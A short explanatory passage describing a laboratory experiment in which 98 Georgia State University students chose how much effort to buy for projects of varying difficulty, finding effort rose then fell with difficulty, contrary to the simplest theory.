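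People don't follow the simplest theory exactly either. In a laboratory experiment, 98 students at Georgia State University chose how much effort to buy for projects of varying difficulty. The chance of success was half the effort plus half the project's ease, both on a scale from 0 to 1, so a unit of effort added the same amount to the chance at every difficulty. The students bought more effort as projects got harder, up to a point, and then less, whereas the simplest theory predicts that difficulty would make no difference. A larger bonus for success had the most effect on projects of medium and high difficulty.
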